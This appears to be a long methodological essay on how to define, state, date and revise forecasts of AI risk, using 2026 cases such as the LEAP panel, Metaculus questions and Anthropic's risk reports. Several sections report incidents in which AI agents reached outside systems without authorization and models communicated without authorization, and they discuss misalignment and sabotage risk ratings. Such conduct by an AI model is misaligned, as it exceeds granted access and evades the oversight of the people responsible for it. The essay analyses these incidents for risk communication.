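The question is still biased toward "no", because an attack counts only if an agency confirms the AI's role. Metaculus accepts a heavy burden of proof in some cases, provided that the question has a clear way to resolve as either "yes" or "no". If a forecaster thinks such an attack has a 10% chance of happening, and that an agency would confirm the AI's role in time in half of such cases, she should answer 5%. She should also publish the 10%, because a company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know the chance of an attack, confirmed or not.

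### The LEAP question on restricting a release

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company could comply only by shutting both models off for every customer. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that they stayed off for 18 days. The institute ruled that the order did not count,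 because it came after the models' release.

The ruling follows the written criterion, as it should. But the institute introduced the topic to readers as "when a major government will restrict an AI model release", and someone who remembered only that phrase would probably think such a restriction had just happened. One item on the Metaculus checklist for catching this problem is whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

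Even the full wording is open to dispute. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 was available to general users but Mythos 5 had only a limited release. A critic could therefore argue that Mythos 5 had never had an initial public release and that the order prevented one. The institute's reading is more natural, since cutting off existing users is closer to a recall.

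"Release" also has a meaning in export law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the government, in its letter to Anthropic, treated remote access to a model through an API (the connection that lets customers' software use the model) as a "release" subject to export controls. In that sense, the government did restrict a release on June 12. The firm adds that the Commerce Department had consistently taken a different view of remote access to cloud software. A question writer who relied on the legal term would therefore also have had to specify its meaning as of a particular date.

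A harder case for the institute followed within two weeks, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI began with a preview for around 20 companies. By July 8 the administration had cleared a public launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

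This time the timing fits LEAP's criterion, at least if "public" excludes a preview by invitation. The rules for Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* explicitly excluded such previews, since private access did not count as a release. It is still doubtful whether the government restricted anything. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its situation as voluntary. Panelists who expected a late date had argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and the GPT-5.6 preview had elements of both. The institute said it would watch the news about GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met the criteria.

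Other forecasting sites define the event differently. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts orders about models already on the market, but not requests that a company could legally refuse. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts only legally enforceable controls that apply broadly, which excludes an order to a single company.

| Question | The June 12 order to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 |
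|---|---|---|
| LEAP | No, the models were already out | Left open by the institute |
| Manifold | No, but the same order to OpenAI or xAI would count | No, if compliance was voluntary |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | No, it applied to one company | No, it was not a legally enforceable rule |

All three questions concern government limits on frontier AI, but they differ too much for a forecast of one to be used for another. Manifold's users put their event at 40% before 2027, well above the LEAP experts' 25% by 2028, although the Manifold question covers only two companies and a shorter period. Part of the gap may come from Manifold's broader definition of a restriction. Another part probably comes from timing, because the Manifold question dates from after the June 12 order and the LEAP experts answered before it. The Manifold market also had very little betting, so its 40% is weak evidence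 of what informed people believed.

The Manifold author listed borderline cases and ruled on each in advance, a practice every question writer could copy. The list includes a company that withholds a model because a government testing body found a problem, and an order that the government withdraws within 72 hours. For LEAP, rulings on a recall, an informal request and a limited preview would have covered everything that happened that June.

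### Letting the developer decide

A forecast question can use the developer's own announcement as its criterion, as in "Will OpenAI declare before 2027 that one of its models has reached Critical in cybersecurity?" Anyone can check such an announcement because it is public and has a date. But the developer controls both the announcement and the threshold, and OpenAI has already reworded its definition of Critical since 2023.

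A developer can also declare a threshold reached as a precaution. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model will have a dangerous ability. She puts the chance of a declaration at 70% if the model has the ability and 20% if it doesn't. The probability of a declaration is then 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.21 + 0.14 = 35%. If the developer makes the declaration, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 60%. The forecaster would score a clear "yes" despite the 40% chance that the model lacks the ability.

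The opposite error is also possible, because a company that wants to avoid a declaration can postpone the decisive test or replace its framework. The Metaculus checklist advises against making a question depend on an individual or group saying particular words, unless these are formal or well-defined terms. "Critical" is a formal term, but the company whose behavior people are trying to forecast defines it.

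A writer who uses a declaration anyway should copy the threshold's wording into the question, so that later changes don't affect it, and should say whether a precautionary declaration counts. Adding a second question about the ability itself also helps, because an outside evaluator could settle it with a fixed test. The question about the declaration is still useful to a regulator or customer who needs to know when the promised safeguards will begin.

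A question can also go unanswered when a government makes the decision. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a developer had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The 31 forecasters gave a median probability of 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question, so nobody received a score. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't fit them. If the facts remain unclear, it resolves the question as "ambiguous", which also leaves it unscored.

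### Disclosure lag and the waiting period

An incident can happen before a question's deadline but become public long after it. This disclosure lag was several months for three sets of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached external systems without authorization.

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
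| Google | May | September | 3 to 5 months |
| Australia's Medicare portal | June | September | 2 to 4 months |

On July 1, someone scoring the question "Will an AI agent reach an outside organization's computer system without authorization between April 1 and June 30, 2026?" would have found no public report of these incidents and recorded a "no". By July 30 the answer was known to be "yes", and by autumn there were three separate grounds for it. A forecaster who had said 90% would have lost points because of the mistaken "no", and if nobody had corrected it, she would have wrongly lowered her next estimate.

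Part of the lag comes before the developer knows about the incident. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It then took a week to tell the public, so a law requiring prompt disclosure would have shortened the delay very little.

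Questions about incidents should therefore include a waiting period between the deadline for the event and the final answer. Six months is a reasonable minimum, since it exceeds the longest lag in the table. For the question above, the answer on July 1 would have been "provisionally no" and could have become a final "no" only at the end of December. Metaculus already allows something similar for elections, where a question can resolve on the first results and resolve again if the final count differs.

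Six months may still be too short. An April 2026 incident that takes longer than about six months to be disclosed would still be hidden in early October, so the known lags are shorter on average than the lags of all incidents. The waiting period should grow if later disclosures are slower.

Waiting also biases calibration results that are calculated early, because a "yes" can become final as soon as the evidence appears, whereas a "no" becomes final only when the waiting period ends. Suppose a forecaster gave 20% to each of ten events and two happened. Her record is perfect, but halfway through the waiting period only the two "yes" answers would be final, and she would seem to have given 20% to events that always happen. The calculation should include only questions whose waiting periods have ended, whatever their answers.

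A writer who can't wait can ask about disclosure instead: "Will a developer publicly report such an incident by June 30?" This question has a firm answer on July 1, but disclosure is a different event from the incident and is less likely. If an incident has an 80% chance of happening, and a 40% chance of being publicly reported by the deadline if it does happen, the probability of a report by the deadline is 32%.

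### What counts as an incident, and who reports it

Many questions about incidents are resolved by checking a database, and each database has its own definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies AI news as an "incident" if harm has already occurred and as a "hazard" if there is a credible risk of future harm. Software applies these labels, sometimes questionably. For example, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* is labeled a "hazard" on the grounds that no harm or incident has occurred, although its own summary mentions recent cyber incidents inside the company.

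The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, includes alleged harm and near misses in its definition of an incident. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which companies must report to the authorities.

| System | What counts | Where the cases come from | An agent enters an outside system but does no damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Harm that has occurred | News articles, labeled by software | Probably a hazard |
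| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Probably an incident |
| EU serious-incident reporting | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The companies themselves | Probably not a serious incident |

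A forecaster could reasonably expect dozens of "incidents" next year under one definition and none under another. A question that uses any of these systems should therefore name the system, give the date of the definition and say who makes the final decision if a label looks wrong.

All three systems miss cases. The OECD monitor depends on the press, and the AI Incident Database depends on someone noticing an event and submitting it. Victims may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent. In Europe, a signatory to the Code of Practice has between two and 15 days to report, depending on the kind of harm, but the period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. The reports go to the authorities, so even full compliance wouldn't give independent forecasters a public count.

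Staff can also know about an incident without senior management learning of it. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team noticed its models communicating without authorization in late May but nobody escalated the matter. He also complains that Anthropic did not answer when he asked how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environment.

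The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people search. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one per 47,000. That rate can't support a forecast yet, because Casar was still asking which months, models and kinds of test the review covered, and whether there were other incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic might not have searched, in which case its count for those months would have been zero.

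Better reporting can therefore look like growing danger. Suppose ten incidents occur in each of two years, and companies disclose three in the first year and six in the second. The count doubles although the number of incidents stays the same. A forecaster who predicts next year's database entries has to estimate both how often companies' models will misbehave and how much the companies will search for incidents and disclose them. She should publish the two estimates separately.

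## Stating the number

After defining the event, a forecaster has to choose how to express its probability. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists the usual forms: a precise value, a range, a phrase such as "it is not very likely", or a combination. The forecaster also has to choose a time window, say whether the estimate depends on a condition, and decide how many digits to report.

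### Word or number

Readers attach very different numbers to the same word. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers meant by phrases such as "very unlikely". Each person gave a lowest, a best and a highest figure, and the researchers measured how much this range overlapped with the official range for the phrase. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. People who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%.

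Answers varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely", which is a problem for reports on rare dangers. People also interpret milder words differently. In *Words and numbers*, a study of 197 medical and journalism students, a quarter of the journalism students put "probably" at 5 or lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and another quarter put it at 8 or higher.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 language models on 11 expressions like "unlikely" and found that the models assign them higher probabilities than people do. A model that turns "unlikely" into a number while summarizing a safety report may therefore overstate the risk.

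Some organizations that prefer words to numbers have fixed the meaning of those words with official scales. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

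| US directive ICD 203 | UK Probability Yardstick | IPCC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
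| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

A US intelligence analyst would call a 15% risk "very unlikely", but an IPCC author would call it only "unlikely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 4% risk is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Someone who reads "unlikely" could reasonably take it to mean 10–33%, since the writer would otherwise have chosen "very unlikely".

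A scale helps only if readers look at it. Wintle and colleagues gave some participants a link to the official table, and fewer than half opened it. The average overlap in that group was 39%, barely better than with no table. When the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the average overlap was 66%.

The UK government says it keeps the words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Other intelligence analysts have tried numbers. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to an article published by the CIA. A Canadian intelligence unit printed numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011. Its staff resisted at first, partly because the figures might look like scientific measurements,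 but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments. A forecaster who worries about false precision can round the number and explain where it came from, and her readers will still know more than if she had written "unlikely".

The scales are least useful for the rare catastrophes that dominate the debate about AI. ICD 203 has no phrase for probabilities below 1%, and the UK yardstick uses "remote chance" for everything up to about 5%. The IPCC's lowest category includes both a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of one in a million. If the event would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $5 billion in the first case and $1 million in the second, so the two risks justify very different spending on prevention.

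Adding more words for probabilities below 1% probably wouldn't solve this, and a number such as "1 in 5,000" is much safer. Each step on a useful scale for rare events would have to multiply the probability, perhaps by ten, but people tend to read scales as if the steps were equal. The European avalanche danger scale, for example, has five levels, and its designers intend the danger to rise exponentially. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked users of the Scottish forecasts how likely a person crossing a steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. The average answers were 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%, which rise almost linearly. Only about 11% of the users gave answers that rose in ever larger steps, and professional forecasters misread the scale in much the same way.

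### Likelihood and confidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A forecaster might give 50% to a coin toss and 50% to a political event she knows almost nothing about. The IPCC guidance therefore has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

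Under the British system, analysts rate their analytical confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The US directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Anthropic's rating of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" combines the two in one phrase.

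Even trained authors find it hard to distinguish confidence from likelihood. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of later IPCC reports, cites criticism that the panel's authors applied the two scales inconsistently and that the differences between them remain unclear. A report on AI risk can avoid much of this confusion by giving the probability as a number and describing the evidence in an ordinary sentence, such as "This estimate rests on three known incidents and the judgment of two specialists."

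### The case against numbers

Critics think that giving a probability for some events is worse than giving none. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic. She can point to the frequency of similar events, derive the probability from a reliable theory, or ask people to trust her judgment because of her forecasting record.

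They argue that the first two work for asteroid impacts but fail for extinction through AI. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

Forecasters must then rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate.

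A forecaster's record can't show whether their estimates of very small risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the exact true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule.

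The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that aren't rare. If both instead answered the same 1,500 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the better forecaster would have roughly a 95% chance of coming out ahead under the same rule. A company could collect that many questions about failures of ordinary software, but nobody could do so for the end of civilization, so the objection holds for the events Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

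Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers are a good way to communicate risk. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that in such cases experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, disagreed, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. According to a summary posted with it, the probabilities make forecasters accountable, by showing who consistently predicts AI progress well, and complement tools such as scenario planning. Accountability is a good reason to give probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, but it offers little support for estimates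 of extinction, because skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over.

The podcast Doom Debates replied more harshly in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, the theory of how to revise probabilities given evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that these particular estimates are unreliable and that nobody has justified them, not that a unique event can't have a probability.

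A stronger reply is that a government still has to judge the risk even if it ignores the estimates. If it decides not to restrict AI, it is judging that the risk is low enough, on no better basis than the estimates it rejected. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a political principle, and it won't persuade someone who would rather place the burden on the companies creating the risk. Both sides could still accept Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice to publish the method and evidence with every forecast and to prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates.

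The objection is strongest for extinction or a permanent loss of control caused by AI systems that don't exist yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about. A published probability of extinction mainly records what somebody believes. It helps readers compare beliefs and follow how they change, but it shouldn't decide a policy by itself.

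The objection is much weaker for forecasts of break-ins by AI agents next year, or of when a model will pass a fixed test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor forecasting such milestones, although they warn that an event defined narrowly enough to check may not matter. They agreed with the 96% probability that Metaculus users gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

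### A point or a range

Forecasters often give a range instead of a single probability, partly to show humility, but a range such as "2–10%" can mean several things. A panel may mean that the middle half of its members gave answers between 2% and 10%. One forecaster may mean that she would be surprised if further research moved her estimate outside that range. Another may mean 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone else may be unwilling to commit to a number. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilizational catastrophe could be any of the last three.

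*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. A range that shows only how far the experts' best guesses differ therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

For a single event that either happens or doesn't, one person's range of probabilities can be reduced to a single number. Suppose Clara thinks the risk of an accident is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, depending on a fact she doesn't know. Her probability is the average, 5%. Dan is sure the risk is 5%. The two should pay the same for insurance today, but Clara should pay more than Dan for a test that would reveal the missing fact, because the result would move her estimate to 1% or 9%. Her range is therefore useful to someone deciding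 whether to commission more research.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, thinks that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He would rather tell readers that we probably live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%. This is informative, but on its own it is a poor guide to action, because most of the risk may lie in the less likely cases, as with Anthropic's "low" rating. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the risk is probably below 3%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 12.6%.

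A range is clearer when it describes a quantity, such as a date or a sum of money. In the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. A company can plan for the higher figure because it knows how likely the experts think losses of that size are.

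The simplest way to report the probability of an event is to give a point estimate followed by a labeled range, for example "5%; the middle half of the panel answered 2–10%".

### The time window

Respondents in the same wave of LEAP estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters, and 35% among members of the public.

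A reader who wants to compare the 62% with an estimate for next year needs a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. About 24.5 years lay between the survey and the end of 2050. If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of getting through all of them without such an event is the yearly chance of avoiding one, multiplied by itself 24.5 times. The experts' figure leaves a 38% chance of no event, so the yearly probability is

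1 − 0.38^(1/24.5) ≈ 3.9%, or about 4% a year.

The superforecasters' 70% works out at 4.8% a year and the public's 35% at 1.7%.

Dividing 62% by 24.5 years gives 2.5% a year, which is too low because it would produce only a 47% chance by 2050. Multiplying 4% a year by 24.5 years is also wrong, because it would make the event seem almost certain.

The hazard may not be constant. AI systems could become more dangerous as they spread, or safer as people learn to control them. The panel's dates allow a rough check. Assuming that the event occurs, experts gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. If "occurs" means by 2050, multiplying these figures by 62% gives the unconditional probabilities for those dates.

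| By the end of | Constant hazard | 62% × the panel's conditional dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 16% |
| 2035 | 31% | 31% |
| 2050 | 62% | 62% |

The two paths are close. Taken literally, the panel's dates imply a hazard of about 3% a year through 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% afterwards. These differences are too small to show that experts expect a peak in the early 2030s.

The institute's summary states the condition only for the 50% for 2035. If the 25% for 2031 were unconditional, the yearly hazard would fall from about 5% before the end of 2031 to 2% over the next four years, then double. It makes much more sense to read the 25% as conditional too, but readers shouldn't have to work this out.

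Multiplying medians from different questions is also risky, because the median answers may come from different people. Take three forecasters who answer two questions:

| Forecaster | Event by 2050 | By 2035, if it happens by 2050 | Implied chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| B | 62% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 62% | 50% | 19% |

The two medians multiply to 31%, but only C thinks the chance by 2035 is anywhere near that high, and the median of the three implied answers is 19%. To find the panel's real median for 2035, the institute would have to multiply each member's two estimates and then take the median of the results, or ask about 2035 directly.

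### The condition

LEAP also asked about a much larger event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered once assuming slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
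|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 percentage points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 percentage points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 percentage points |

The Forecasting Research Institute presented this as "a roughly 5x increase" in the probability of catastrophe. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The headline gives no year, so a reader concerned with the next few years would underestimate how much the panel thinks speed matters. Readers could also overestimate the added risk by 2030, because a twelvefold rise sounds more alarming than a fivefold one but adds less than one percentage point. A report should print both conditional probabilities so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

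The ratios compare medians, so they have the same weakness as the products above. The institute was more careful with the share of total catastrophic risk that comes from AI. It calculated each respondent's ratio first and then took the median, which was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The two columns don't give an overall risk, which also depends on how likely each scenario is and on the risk in the moderate scenario between them. The 23% that the institute reported for LEAP's rapid scenario in 2025 is the share of panelists that the average expert expects to say, in 2030, that this scenario is the closest match. It is not the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticized how the survey had framed the three scenarios. According to a comment under *Introducing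 LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its report, which now explains what the 23% means.

The difference is large. An expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen, but expected 23% of her colleagues to disagree, would also have answered 23%.

The condition should also be observable early enough to act on. LEAP's scenarios describe AI in 2030, so nobody can be sure which one applies until the first forecast period is almost over. A government that wants to use the 1% estimate in 2028 first has to judge whether progress is on course to be rapid. A condition such as "if an AI system passes a named test before July 2028" would be more useful to it.

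### Precision

The number of useful digits depends on how close the probability is to 0 or 100%. Rounding the experts' 62% to 60% would lower the yearly figure from 3.9% to 3.7%, which hardly matters. Rounding 0.08% to the nearest whole percent would give 0%, which means the event is impossible. One significant figure is enough for most estimates below 10%, so 0.08% can be written as is or as "about 1 in 1,250". Near 100%, the same rule applies to the chance that the event won't happen.

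Calculation can also add extra digits. The ratio of 12.5 looks exact, but it could be anywhere from 6 to 19 if the experts who answered 1% would have been equally happy with anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. "More than ten times" would fairly summarize the point estimates, with a note on how rough they are.

The survey form also limits precision. The slider that Ebert and colleagues used accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so nobody could give a slope a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing an avalanche. People also gave different estimates for the lowest danger level depending on whether they had to answer with a percentage or a number of slopes out of 100. Organizers of a panel that estimates rare events should let people enter fractions of a percent and should publish the exact wording of the question.

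The wording of a probability also affects how people react to it. The IPCC guidance notes that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggests reporting both.

### A model entry

The invented entry below uses the previous section's question about AI-assisted cyberattacks, with a 10% chance of an attack and a 5% chance of an attack that an agency confirms in time.

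| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A cyberattack that begins in 2027, causes at least $1 billion in direct losses by June 30, 2028, and in which a general-purpose AI model found the flaw, wrote the attack code or operated inside the victim's network |
| Estimate | 10% (90% that no such attack happens) |
| In words | Very unlikely (5–20% in US directive ICD 203) |
| Chance that the question resolves "yes" | 5%, because an agency may not confirm the model's role in time |
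| Time window | One year, so the 10% is already a yearly figure |
| Conditions | 22% if criminals obtain a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself before July 2027, and 6% if they don't. The forecaster thinks the first case is 25% likely: 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% = 10% |
| Range | 5–20%. The forecaster is 80% sure that another month of research would leave her estimate within these limits |
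| Evidence | Limited. Few public reports describe what AI did in a large attack, and the estimate relies heavily on tests of current models |
| Method | One forecaster's judgment, starting from the number of billion-dollar attacks in past years |
| Information cut-off | October 1, 2026 |
| Resolution criterion | The full question, printed in an appendix |

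## Dating and revising an estimate

The cyberattack entry above has an information cut-off of October 1, 2026, the last date of the evidence the forecaster used. If a developer released a much stronger model on October 10 and she published her 10% estimate on October 20, the cut-off would show that she hadn't taken the new model into account. Many readers would otherwise assume that she had.

She should also give the date of judgment, the day she settled on the number, because the time left before the deadline runs from that day. For a survey, this is a range of dates. LEAP's experts answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026, so they could not have known about the US government's June 12 order to Anthropic, although later readers of the results could have. The publication date shows how old the evidence was when readers first saw the estimate.

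Developers release new models every few months, so an estimate needs a list of the models it covers. It also needs an expiry date, after which readers should stop relying on it unless the forecaster has renewed it.

### The dates in Anthropic's reports

Two Anthropic reports show how these dates work in practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a trial run for possible later obligations. It concentrates on evidence up to August 20, 2025, when the company's researchers finished the draft they sent to reviewers. The second is the Risk Report of August 2026.

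| | Pilot report | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | August 20, 2025, with some later edits | July 15, 2026, with some later information |
| Published | October 28, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |
| Gap | 69 days | 30 days |
| Models covered | Those in use in summer 2025 | Those on public release on July 15, plus the most capable internal ones |
| Expiry | Conditions under which the conclusions extend to later models | None, but the next report is due three to six months later |

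Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows at most 30 days between a report's "coverage date" and its publication, and the August report used all 30. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The report does not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the July 15 coverage date.

Under the policy, a report may include information from after its coverage date, but Anthropic doesn't promise that this newer information is complete. Anthropic attributed the most important change in the August report to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic made their best-known disclosures on July 21 and July 30, after the report's coverage date of July 15. Readers who treated that date as a strict cut-off would mistakenly think that Anthropic had ignored these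 disclosures. If they looked only at the publication date, they might assume that Anthropic had examined the disclosures fully, when it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident involving its Mythos 5 model.

A forecaster can give a cut-off date for the evidence she collected systematically, such as test results, and then list the later events she considered.

### From "very low" to "low"

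In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In this threat, which Anthropic had called "sabotage" in February, a model misuses its access inside an organization.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned models despite safeguards, so the rating is not a probability. According to thezvi's summary, the company breaks this down into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

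Suppose the probability of misalignment is 1%, the expected harm from it is one million deaths, and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of that harm. The risk is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.20 = 2,000 expected deaths. If an incident showed that safeguards would fail to prevent 40%, the risk would double to 4,000, but the probability of misalignment would still be 1%, so it would be wrong to report that it had doubled.

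In the system card for its later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the higher rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence.

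But the incidents are new evidence about how far to trust the arguments. Suppose the expected harm is 1,000 deaths if the arguments are sound and 50,000 if they are not. A company that is 98% sure of its arguments should expect 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,980 deaths. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the estimate roughly triples to 5,900, even though the company still thinks the arguments are probably sound.

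thezvi doubts that they support "very low" at all. One step in Anthropic's case rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that this step only justifies leaving engineered misalignment out of the analysis. In that case the rating covers less than its name suggests. thezvi himself leans toward calling the overall risk "medium".

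No strict definition separates "very low" from "low", so nobody outside the company can tell how much the estimate changed. The ratings from earlier in the year show that the words correspond only loosely to the estimate.

| 2026 | Rating of sabotage or misalignment risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Very low but not negligible | First report under the new policy |
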